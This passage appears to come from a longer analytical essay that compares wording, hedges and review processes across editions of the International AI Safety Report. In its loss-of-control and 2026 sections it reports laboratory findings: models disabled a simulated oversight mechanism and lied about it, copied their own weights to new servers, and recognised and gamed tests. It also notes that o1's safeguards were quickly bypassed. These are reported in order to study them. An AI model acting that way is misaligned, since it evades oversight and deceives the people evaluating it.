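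An appendix to the interim report, headed "Differing views", has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish member of the Expert Advisory Panel. In the first, Seoighe objects that the report's general tone is "excessively negative". He grants that the writers describe the future of AI as open, but warns that their language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone does, which might reduce the report's impact on policymakers.

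In the second note, Seoighe asks for future editions to assess how generative AI affects public information, education and democracy, and to cover regulation as well as technical solutions. Seoighe also calls the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a particular claim. Seoighe does not identify an overconfident sentence or a missing hedge, so the notes show that the option worked but reveal little about how the wording changed. The first note does raise a problem that checking individual sentences would miss. The interim report stresses that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but it spends 27 pages on risks and deliberately omits a full assessment of benefits. A reader could believe every hedge and still come away with a gloomier picture than the evidence supports. The appendix contains no reply from the Chair, so it is unclear whether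 Bengio rejected the objection or accepted part of it and toned something down.

The silence of the other 31 panel members is harder to interpret. Some had probably got what they wanted earlier. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said in the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* that the report had incorporated Zeng's major suggestions "at different levels". Others may have agreed with the text, lacked the time to reread some 130 pages, or preferred not to have their country named beside a complaint. Their silence doesn't mean that everyone agreed, because the contributors themselves declare that they did not all agree. The appendix also wouldn't show objections from the 16 writers and 26 senior advisers, since only panel members could add a note.

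### Too alarming or too timid?

Like Seoighe, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes the report's focus on risk. It lists this among the report's limitations, since many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits of AI. The paper still calls the overview of risks "sober yet prudent" and credits the writers with acknowledging major uncertainties. This is mostly an outside view, though one of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, also belonged to the interim report's writing group.

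The opposite complaint, that the report was too timid, came up only indirectly. Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, called the listed concerns "well-worn". Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, said in the government's press release that "much remains unclear" but that public leaders needed to act on present harms and prepare for later ones. Bengio, in his personal essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wrote of extreme AI risks that "we are still not taking them seriously enough". He was writing about the public and politicians, not criticizing the interim report. But the essay expresses more worry than anything in the report's section on loss of control, which suggests that the Chair did not simply write his personal opinions into it.

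The hedges reached the press. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with the lack of agreement. It took its description of the disagreement almost word for word from the UK government's press release, so the press office deserves some of the credit for that coverage. The press office was less careful about the report's status. Its release announced "new research supported by over 30 nations", although the writers had summarised existing research and the disclaimer said they did not speak for any government.

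### The case for a deciding Chair

One advantage is speed. The interim report took six months. If an assessment of AI took as long as a round of climate reports, it would describe systems that nobody used any more.

Giving the Chair the final decision also means that no one else has a veto. The panel had members from 30 countries, among them the United States, China and Saudi Arabia. If each had been able to block a sentence, members who disagreed about the risk of loss of control could have objected to both "likely" and "implausible", and the easiest compromise would have been to cut both. Pouget and colleagues similarly argue that independent scientists can address uncertain matters such as forecasts and scenarios, which governments could more easily politicise if they helped with the drafting.

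The published text fits this argument, since both words are still there, but it does not prove that the Chair's authority kept them in. Clause 8 required the writers to report disagreement, and a panel with a veto might have accepted the same sentence.

### The case against

The main objection is that so much depends on one person with known views. Bengio influenced the choice of scope and contributors, well before the final wording, and also ran the panel's meetings. The interim report names three other people from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal: one of the writers, the scientific coordinator and a member of the secretariat. Bengio does try to keep his roles as chair and researcher apart. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, for example, he argues for an international agreement as a researcher, "not in his role as chair". However, readers of the report cannot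 separate the two roles.

If Bengio's views affected the text, they most likely did so in the conclusion. It states that the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that one should act against a serious threat before the evidence is complete, implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. This comes close to a policy recommendation, which clause 11 forbids. Bengio also argues in a personal essay that uncertainty about AI leads to the precautionary principle. Many scientists accept that principle, so the overlap doesn't show who wrote the sentence. But the writers took care to present opposing views elsewhere and mention none here, although some people would respond to the same uncertainty by waiting for better evidence.

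The secretariat, hosted by the UK's AI Safety Institute, also raises doubts. The interim report thanks the institute for support, comments and feedback, so one government body apparently both commented on the report and housed the staff who coordinated the edits. Pouget and colleagues call the institute's expertise "a significant boon" to the report but warn that government-funded institutes remain subject to domestic interests and political influence. Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the secretariat added or removed hedges.

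Pouget and colleagues also object that the UK set the rules "unilaterally" and that the few dozen countries involved were mostly rich. Governments with no part in the process have less reason to accept its findings, however well hedged. They therefore propose two reports: a slower UN report that governments help to write, and a yearly one on advanced AI, with an international group of independent academics in editorial control. Such a group would depend less on any one scientist's opinions. But unless it voted, its members would have to agree on the wording and would again be tempted to settle on something vague.

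## The January 2025 report: comments from companies and civil society

In a closing note to the interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, explained that the organisers had excluded private-sector representatives "to avoid conflicts of interest". He invited companies to send evidence for the next edition because they had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had produced research on its risks, which the report already cited. He also invited civil society groups, few of which had contributed to the interim report.

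The exclusion was never complete. The UK government's membership list identifies Hiroaki Kitano, Japan's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, as executive deputy president and chief technology officer of Sony Group. The nominees of Mexico and the Philippines also came from private companies. All three represented their countries, not their employers.

The UK government published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, after 14 companies and 19 civil society groups had reviewed it. Some of these companies make the products that the report assesses.

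### Who reviewed the draft

The full report had 96 contributors: the Chair, a scientific lead, 29 writers, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The outside reviewers are not among the 96. The acknowledgements list their organisations but not the people who wrote the comments.

The companies that commented include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and China's Zhipu. OpenAI is not among them, although the writers discuss its models throughout the report. Smaller companies had other stakes in the text. Advai, for example, sells AI testing, so it would benefit if governments concluded that others besides developers should test AI models.

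"Civil society" covers a wide range of organisations, from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute to RAND and the Royal Society. The Australian government set up the country's temporary AI expert group, yet lists it among its civil society and industry contributors. Some reviewers also had colleagues who worked on the report. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute each employed one of the writers, and the Carnegie Endowment employed a senior adviser.

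### What a comment could achieve

Outside reviewers could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it or ask for a dissent note. According to the UK government's page on the report, the secretariat organised the review, and the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed".

The government's claim that industry had no influence over the content is hard to take literally, because Bengio's foreword credits the reviewers from industry and civil society with making the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been". If a comment leads the writers to add a paragraph, it has influenced the content. The government probably meant that no company could dictate the wording, which is a weaker and more believable claim.

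The comments are not public. The UK government's rules of February 2024 call for a process that is "open and publicly known", except where government confidentiality or security classification prevents it. Companies' trade secrets are not among the exceptions. The organisers could reply that the rule requires them to publish the procedure, not every comment. A company may also correct a mistake about its own model more frankly if competitors and journalists won't read the correction, but it may ask for a favourable edit more readily too. The climate panel publishes its review comments and still receives thousands of them from experts.

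### What readers learn about interests

The contributor list shows where each contributor works, but not their shareholdings, consultancies or research grants. In two cases it also mentions a later move. Pascale Fung, for example, "contributed as a Senior Adviser prior to taking up her role at Meta".

The writers disclose more about their sources, again marking company reports and preprints with an asterisk. Read literally, the rule exempts a journal article written entirely by company staff, and the writers warn that the marking is not exhaustive. The asterisk is still useful because it also appears in the running text, next to the claim the source supports.

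The report marks citations of studies by Meta with an asterisk, but it does not mark changes made in response to review comments, so readers could not tell if a writer had rephrased a sentence because Meta objected to it.

### No dissent notes this time

The interim report had a section for dissent notes, which contained two objections from Ciarán Seoighe. The full report's table of contents lists no such section, although Seoighe was still on the panel as Ireland's nominee and the contributors again state that they disagree on several questions. Panel members may have got the changes they wanted, or decided that a dissent note was not worth writing.

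Some of the new text addresses the kind of complaint Seoighe had made about the report's bleak tone. The writers now say that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications", and warn that uncertainty about its future "can evoke fatalism". No source attributes these additions to Seoighe's note.

The executive summary's account of expert disagreement over loss of control also changed. The new summary includes the three positions experts held, from "implausible" to "likely", which the interim report's summary had left out. But it drops the explanation that experts often disagree because they expect society to take different precautions.

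The writers also dropped a reason from the conclusion. In May 2024 they had argued that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to broker consensus. In January 2025 they wrote only that "there is an urgent need to work towards international agreement". Readers who reject the principle therefore have less to dispute. The call for action sounds firmer, although the writers give less support for it.

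### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. The reviewers had opposed interests in how the report treated open release. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models and Hugging Face hosts such models for download, while Anthropic sells access to Claude without releasing the weights. A strong warning about open release would hurt Meta and Hugging Face and might help Anthropic.

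The interim report covered open-source models in part of one paragraph, in a list of technical risk factors, and its writers said they were not assessing the models' overall impact. The full report has a section of about eight pages on the subject. It distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share them, and describes a spectrum of release from fully closed to fully open.

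The wording on whether a model's release can be reversed became more conditional. The interim report had stated that there was "no practical way to erase the model from the market". The new section still says that nobody can recall every copy, and notes that a leading model such as Llama-3.1-405B fits on a USB stick. But it adds that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users looking for an easy way to cause harm, though a determined user would still find a copy.

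The writers also began to distinguish between risks. Early studies suggested that chatbots from 2023 did not significantly increase the risk of biological weapons, because people with only an internet connection found the relevant information about as often as people who also had a chatbot. For sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, the writers report that several studies show a significant increase due to the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. This claim is much firmer than anything in the interim report about open models.

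Both versions use the idea of marginal risk, the additional risk from releasing a model compared with what people can already do using closed models or other technology. The January version added that a "high-level consensus has emerged" in favour of judging openness this way. The consensus is on using this measure, not on how large the risk is, since the section also states that most current research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. It also warns that successive releases could each add a little risk but add a great deal together, so regulators need to decide first how much risk they will tolerate.

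The executive summary mentions the consensus but neither of these limits. A minister who reads only the summary could easily assume that researchers have measured the marginal risk of open models and found it acceptable or unacceptable. Nearly two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison at the time of release cannot determine how much harm follows.

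On competition, the section includes arguments for both sides. Open weights help small developers build products they could not otherwise afford. But companies that release them may also strengthen their own position, because their models become the industry standard, outsiders improve those models for free, and the companies can recruit those outsiders. Meta's Llama is given as an example of a model that is becoming a standard. The writers conclude that open release probably increases competition among companies that build applications, but that its effect on competition among model developers is less certain.

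In a weaker passage, the writers cite an estimate that a €1 billion investment in open-source software in the EU in 2018 produced an economic impact of €65–95 billion, then suggest that "a similar impact might be expected" from open-weight AI under an open-source licence. This claim relies heavily on the word "might", because AI models and ordinary software differ in what they cost to build and run, and the writers offer no evidence that the ratio carries over.

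Overall, the wording on open-weight models became more conditional and the evidence behind it more specific. This could be due to comments from companies or civil society, new research, or just having eight pages instead of a paragraph.

### Company safety tests

Developers test their models before release, partly by "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its faults. Developers have an interest in readers trusting these tests, while many civil society groups and testing firms want outsiders to have more access. The wording changed as follows:

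| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outsiders | Companies often give auditors too little direct access and information | Outsiders often need more time, access and information than companies typically provide |
| Interests of the testers | Red teams do not always represent the public interest and can be biased | Conflicts of interest can lead to misleading results, and companies typically lack strong incentives to open up |
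| Role of developers | Developers do most of the red-teaming of leading models | Companies' own assessments are essential for safety but insufficient for proper oversight |
| Passing the tests | Tests give no quantitative guarantee of safety | A model can pass current tests and still be unsafe |

Most of these claims became firmer, and the writers had new evidence for some of them. Users got around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. In some cases, outside evaluators had only days to test a model before it came out. One of the two sources for this is OpenAI's report on o1. A company has little reason to invent something embarrassing about itself, so this source is better evidence than readers might assume from the asterisk next to it.

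The new chapter on risk assessment also omits the interim report's plain statement that the developers of leading models do most of the red-teaming themselves. Readers learn that conflicts of interest can distort results, but not how common such conflicts are.

The January 2025 report also includes the commercial and safety reasons that companies give for sharing little information. It cites scholars who argue that outside researchers could have direct access without putting trade secrets at much greater risk.

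The British AI safety institute, which hosts the secretariat, also had an interest in this subject. As an example of progress, the report cites the institute's joint evaluation with its American counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before an upgraded version of the model came out. A finding that governments need more capacity to test models supports the British institute's work. The finding may well be right, but the institute, like others close to the text, stood to gain from it.

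The January 2025 report relied on a company's assessment of its own product, despite the writers' doubts about company tests. The May 2024 report had found no clear evidence that AI helped people obtain dangerous pathogens more easily than the internet did. The January 2025 report included among its key findings that one major AI company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". The executive summary adds the useful hedges that real attempts to build biological weapons still require substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research is classified. The key findings omit these hedges and don't mention the writers' doubts about company assessments.

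Fourteen companies reviewed the draft, and the published text is more critical of company testing than the interim report was. This is some evidence that companies could not veto sentences they disliked. They may still have influenced the text, since the draft may have been even more critical.

### The Chair's note on o3

The writers stopped considering new evidence on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio, the Chair, added a two-page note about the results before the key findings. This brought the report up to date without reopening the text, which would have meant either another round of review or publishing unreviewed changes.

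Bengio writes the note in the first person and admits to a mistaken forecast. He says o3 achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He calls the results evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", and suggests that giving a model more computing power for each problem may overcome earlier limits. He also cites R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers are making this approach cheaper.

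Bengio hedges carefully in the note, pointing out that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks, and no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. The results came from OpenAI's announcement of the model, which was not yet on sale.

Because Bengio left the main text unchanged, readers can tell which sentences went through review and which he added afterwards, and they have no reason to suspect him of quietly rewriting a passage the panel had already seen. As Chair, he had the final say on wording, and a separate signed note was a more transparent way to use that power than editing the text.

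However, the note changes how readers understand the text around it. According to the reviewed text, progress in the coming years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. After reading the Chair's statement that progress may be accelerating, readers will probably give more weight to the fast end of that range, even though the wording is the same. Nothing in the note indicates that the panel or the outside reviewers commented on it, so one person's reading of a company's test results now comes before the conclusions of 96 contributors.

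The report was also updated unevenly. In the key findings and executive summary, daggers on five passages refer readers to the Chair's note. All five passages concern the pace of progress or the difficulty of making policy before the evidence is in. The paragraphs on cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control have no dagger, even though Bengio writes that the o3 results bear on all of these risks and that every risk assessment in the report should be read with those results in mind. A later passage on AI agents gives the top score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, as 42 per cent. The chart in the Chair's note shows that o3 had improved on earlier models on a version of this test, but the passage has no dagger, so someone who reads only that passage would not learn that the figure is old.

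### A comparison with public drafts: the EU code

The comments on the International AI Safety Report are not public, so outsiders cannot trace a change from a reviewer's request to the published sentence. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to allowing this, because the European Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025.

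AI companies can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A change to its list of risks therefore changes what companies have to do, so they have a stronger reason to press for edits to the code than to a science report.

Independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code after hearing from about a thousand participants, including AI companies, civil society groups and academics. Some of them also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired another. Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, was a vice-chair.

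Discrimination is the clearest example of a risk whose status changed between drafts. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among six systemic risks that signatories would have to address. By the third draft, the compulsory list had only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks that companies could consider.

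Civil society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, criticised the decision to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act made the same complaint in a letter to the Commission. Large companies wanted a lighter code in general. In February 2025, before the third draft, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the code's requirements unworkable and Google's Kent Walker called the code a step in the wrong direction, but neither asked in these remarks for discrimination to be removed from the list.

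The final code kept the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This gave the critics back part of what the third draft had removed.

In January 2025, between the second and third drafts, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* stated that evidence of bias in general-purpose AI had increased and that researchers had found subtler forms of it. The drafters may have had a legal reason to leave discrimination off the compulsory list anyway. According to the report's glossary, the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Much simpler systems can discriminate too, so a drafter could accept all the new evidence and still decide that discrimination did not fit the definition.

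From the public drafts, outsiders can date the change to within three months, compare it with what each side asked for, and see that it was partly reversed. They still can't tell whose comments persuaded the chairs. For the International AI Safety Report, outsiders have only the texts from before and after the review, eight months apart.

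## The 2026 report: a narrower scope and no United States backing

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India. Since January 2025 the organisers had changed most of the writers, published two short updates and dropped several subjects, and the United States government had withdrawn its support. Any of these changes could have affected how the writers stated uncertainty, but their effects are hard to separate because the changes overlapped.

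### Which rules applied

Under clause 15 of the UK government's February 2024 rules, the sections on organisation and procedure applied only to the interim report and the full report of January 2025. Those sections gave the Chair the final say on wording and gave panel members the right to a dissent note. Clause 14 called for a review and update of the rules before any further reports.

It is unclear whether this happened. The UK government's page on the second edition's panel and procedures still says that the report can note dissenting views. The only change logged on the page since February 2024 is a new list of panel members in July 2025. The old rules probably carried over. The organisers may instead have agreed on new rules without publishing them, but this would conflict with their principle that the process should be open.

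The published descriptions of who decided the content don't quite match either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" but also that the writing team "jointly had full discretion". They put this team at just over 30 people in one place and at over 100 in another, where they include the Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), seems to extend the discretion to all the contributors. The inconsistency is probably due to loose drafting, but it leaves readers unsure who could have removed a hedge.

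The 2026 table of contents lists no section for dissent notes. The contributors now say they "differ on some points", whereas they previously said they differed on "several questions, minor and major". They may have agreed more, but they give no reason to think so.

### Two short updates

Bengio decided that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described new AI capabilities and their implications for risk. Six weeks later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

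Fewer people worked on these updates than on a full edition. Each had two lead writers, with 16 other writers on the first and 11 on the second. The Expert Advisory Panel gave feedback on both. The acknowledgements list five people who commented on the first and three who commented on the second, but no companies or civil society groups as reviewers.

However, the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), web pages introducing the two documents, name the same four Australian organisations as civil society and industry contributors. All four reviewed the full 2026 report, and the government revised both pages in June 2026, so it may have copied the names from that report. If it did not, the organisers had outside reviewers whom they did not credit.

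On at least one point, the quick October update hedged more than the February 2026 report, which went through full review. The update's highlights reported that "a small number of studies" had found AI models recognising that they were being tested and producing outputs that misled the testers. They added that this evidence came mainly from laboratories and that its meaning for real-world use was very uncertain. The February executive summary stated that it had "become more common" for models to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in tests, and did not mention laboratories. The firmer wording is partly justified, because by then both outside evaluators and developers had seen models recognise tests. But this evidence still came from experiments and pre-release tests, which only the main text makes clear.

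### New writers and an extra round of review

Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the January 2025 report, advised the Chair during planning for the second edition. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, then became lead writers. Three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other writers worked under them. Only 13 of these 33 people had written for the 2025 edition, so some changes in wording may just reflect different writers' habits.

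Bengio and colleagues describe the review as follows:

1. Outside specialists commented on early drafts.
2. The writers combined the drafts into one text.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society commented on this text.
4. The writers, lead writers and Chair considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate".

Consulting specialists first should help the report include the right caveats. A virologist is more likely than a government nominee to notice that a study tested advice on laboratory work, not the work itself. But the description does not specify whether the specialists saw the text again after everyone else had commented. If they did not, they could get a caveat into the draft but not defend it later. The description also does not specify whether panel members saw a near-final version, as the 2024 rules required.

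The report names about 70 "informal reviewers", who are presumably these specialists. It doesn't list their employers, although the 2024 principles call for openness about contributors' interests.

### "Technical feedback only"

The statement that the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only" appears in both updates and in the 2026 report. The January 2025 list of contributors had no such statement. The new text adds that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach.

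IISD, a think tank that reports on international policy, describes a larger role for the panel, saying that it also shapes the report's scope. Deciding which risks to cover goes beyond technical feedback. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) described the report as "backed by" the panel. The organisers thus benefited from the standing of the governments that nominated the panel, while those governments could say that their nominees had only checked the science.

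The restriction may not protect hedges. It prevents panel members from asking the writers to remove a finding because it is inconvenient. But a member can still say that the evidence is too weak for "likely" and suggest "possible" instead, which is a technical comment whatever the motive.

### From many risks to "emerging risks"

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in the foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation". He explains it by saying that rigorous analysis of these risks is especially valuable because they are highly uncertain, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN Panel. The report also points out that the Bletchley Declaration drew attention to risks at the frontier, but acknowledges that the declaration mentioned human rights, fairness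 and privacy too.

According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". That edition, published in January 2025, also had sections on the dominance of a few companies in the AI market and on the divide between countries in AI research, which the footnote does not mention. Neither is in the 2026 table of contents, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, in another foreword, lists "concentration of power" among the topics covered.

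The stated reasons are sensible, but they do not fully explain which subjects the report kept. It kept AI-generated media even though it says the evidence of harm is now robust. Environmental impacts could have qualified as a frontier risk, since developers of leading models use ever more computing power. The plan to complement the UN Panel also left a gap, because that panel did not publish its first report until July.

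The 2026 report dropped these subjects, along with the hedges on them. The January 2025 report had explained that people disagree about what fairness means. Some mathematical results suggest that an AI system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but other researchers argue that it can largely satisfy several. The report also said that there was only initial evidence that politically biased AI systems influence their users' beliefs. These questions were still open a year later. The 2026 chapter on risks includes bias in a table of reliability problems, with "inaccurate and biased medical information" as one example.

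Leaving out a subject avoids both arguments over its wording and the need for a dissent note. It can also do more damage than softening the wording, because a minister who reads even a vague sentence on copyright learns that there is an issue. Some of the dropped subjects were contentious. Copyright, for example, sets AI companies, several of which reviewed the draft, against publishers and artists. But the organisers kept loss of control, one of the most disputed subjects in the field, so they probably weren't trying to avoid disputes. The footnote also makes the omission visible, which is better than not mentioning it.

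The UK government may have influenced the choice. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Planning for the second edition started the same month. The UK government (2025) had agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found it a long-term international home, so the renamed institute kept hosting it. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 report worked at the institute, and the other five worked at Mila, Bengio's research institute.

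The evidence for a link is this timing and the overlap on bias. But the announcement does not explain why the report also dropped privacy, copyright and the environment. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the secretariat's role as "operational support", and under the 2024 rules the Chair decided the scope. Secretariat staff could still have influenced the Chair informally, but the published documents do not show that they did.

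### The United States withholds its name

In January 2025 the UK government listed Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member of the Expert Advisory Panel. Its July 2025 list named Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The list in the 2026 report does not include the United States.

Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the United States had declined to back the report. He said the US gave feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond when asked why.

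The 2024 rules don't mention signing, so the United States mainly withheld the use of its name. Under the climate panel's rules, a delegation can hold up a summary by refusing to agree, but the AI report came out on schedule.

The absence of the United States is also easy to overlook. The 2026 report correctly refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations" (29 countries and three organisations). IISD describes the panel as coming from the countries that took part in the 2023 summit, but its list omits the United States, which also took part.

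American officials may have disliked the report's content, or they may have wanted less involvement with international bodies in general. The second explanation has more support. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered officials to withdraw from several global bodies, and that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI. The United States later voted against the UN Panel as well. But a general policy of withdrawal does not explain why officials first commented on drafts. They were probably still commenting after July, so something in the text may also have mattered to them.

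American researchers and companies took part anyway. About a third of the writers worked at American institutions, including Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft, as they had in 2025, and so did OpenAI, which was not listed as a reviewer that year.

### Loss of control

The wording on loss of control changed in several ways between the two editions:

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
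|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion in the main text | Some consider it implausible, some likely, and some a modest-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it is so severe | Some consider it implausible, and others likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |
| Expert opinion in the executive summary | All three positions | Not mentioned |
| Current AI systems | Experts agree that they pose no meaningful risk | They show early signs of relevant capabilities, but not enough for loss of control |
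| Timing | The necessary capabilities are unlikely within several years unless progress is extremely rapid | Uncertain |
| Mathematical arguments | Explained, with their limitations | Not discussed |

The second position in the 2026 text is broad enough to include both an expert who puts the chance of loss of control at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 60. Readers of the January 2025 text could tell that some experts thought loss of control likely, and the 2026 text does not explain why this view no longer appears separately. Unless those experts had changed their minds, this change softened the text.

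The main text better explains why experts disagree. It traces the dispute to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. It also gives the sceptics' arguments that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

None of this is in the executive summary, which states that current AI systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk but are improving in relevant areas, and that tests may miss dangerous capabilities. Each statement is defensible, but a minister who read only the summary would not learn that some experts consider the scenario implausible. Lack of space hardly justifies the omission, because the same summary describes how economists disagree about jobs.

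The 2026 report also changed the definition of loss of control. The 2025 report defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 summary keeps this wording, but the main text requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". The stricter definition makes it easier to say that current AI systems pose no such risk, and a future incident is less likely to count as loss of control.

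The 2026 report is careful in how it presents new evidence on loss of control. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the same research, a model copied what it had been told was its own code and weights to new servers. The report describes such behaviour as rudimentary and says that the models usually failed in basic ways or were detected. It adds that real loss of control would require several capabilities to work together over long periods, which current AI systems cannot manage.

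The 2026 report then lists the missing evidence under the heading "Evidence gaps". Researchers lack detailed accounts of how loss of control could happen, and there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop into a real risk. The 2025 report put the gaps in an ordinary paragraph, but in 2026 each section on a risk has this heading, so an editor can't delete the gaps without leaving the heading empty. There is no separate heading for disagreement among experts.

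The loss of the mathematical arguments is harder to judge. The earlier report had already questioned how far they applied to real AI systems, and replacing them with experiments arguably improved the evidence. The loss of the sentence on timing is clearer. It gave policymakers a reason to watch the pace of progress, because if progress became extremely rapid, the necessary capabilities could no longer be ruled out within a few years.

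### Biological misuse

On biological weapons, the 2026 report separates what AI systems can do from how they affect the actual risk. It states, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But it says "substantial uncertainty remains" about the effect on risk, because weapons also require materials and the relevant studies are difficult to conduct.

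The 2026 report explains this difficulty well. The most useful experiments, known as uplift studies, compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Researchers who ran one on weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties, so they often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The gap in evidence therefore persists partly because of legal limits, and waiting a year may not close it.

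The 2026 report says that earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but that these studies were small and quickly became outdated. In a newer study, AI systems without safeguards gave "substantial assistance" with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. The sentence doesn't name who ran this study, but its reference, marked with an asterisk for company research, is the one the report uses elsewhere for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. So the strongest evidence of uplift came from a developer that also reviewed the draft. This does not make the result wrong, and a company has some reason not to exaggerate the dangers of its own product. But Anthropic also presents itself as a safety-conscious developer, and naming it in the sentence would have been an easy and useful caveat.

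The wording changed most on the remaining obstacles. The January 2025 report stated as fact that "substantial expertise and resources remain necessary barriers". The 2026 report says that "some experts argue" that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices. Its executive summary says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain people who want such weapons.

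This change is reasonable for expertise, because AI systems had become much better at giving practical advice that people usually learn in a laboratory. It is less clearly justified for materials, because most of the new evidence in the section concerns knowledge, and o3's skill at solving laboratory problems does not give anyone access to a pathogen. Presenting the material barriers as only the view of some experts softened a finding that the new evidence barely addressed. This made the danger sound greater, so softening a sentence can make a report more alarming.

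The report also relies on the decisions of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had no definitive proof of danger but acted as a precaution. In the key developments and the main findings of the section, the report says that companies could not rule out that their models would "meaningfully" help novices. The press release keeps the word "meaningfully", but the executive summary leaves it out, even though almost any source of information could help a novice a little.

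The main text covers two disagreements among experts that the executive summary omits. One is over how much the remaining barriers protect against novices. The other is over whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or makes weapons accessible to people who don't, which matters for policy because there are far more novices than virologists.

### Did the United States affect the wording?

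The United States' refusal to sign probably did not change the report's text, since by Bengio's account the text was already finished. Earlier US comments could have affected it, but nobody has published them.

If American officials influenced the report, they presumably wanted it to make AI sound less dangerous, given the administration's priority of keeping the United States ahead in the technology. Some changes fit this. The report no longer presents experts who consider loss of control likely as a separate group, and it no longer covers bias and environmental impacts. Other changes make AI sound more dangerous. The executive summary no longer mentions the experts who consider loss of control implausible, and the main text is less confident that practical obstacles would stop someone from building a biological weapon.

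This mixture looks more like the result of new authors shortening and updating a text than of one government getting its way. An official could still have secured a particular edit, and the scope could have been narrowed to avoid American objections even if nobody in Washington asked for that.

### Sceptics on the team

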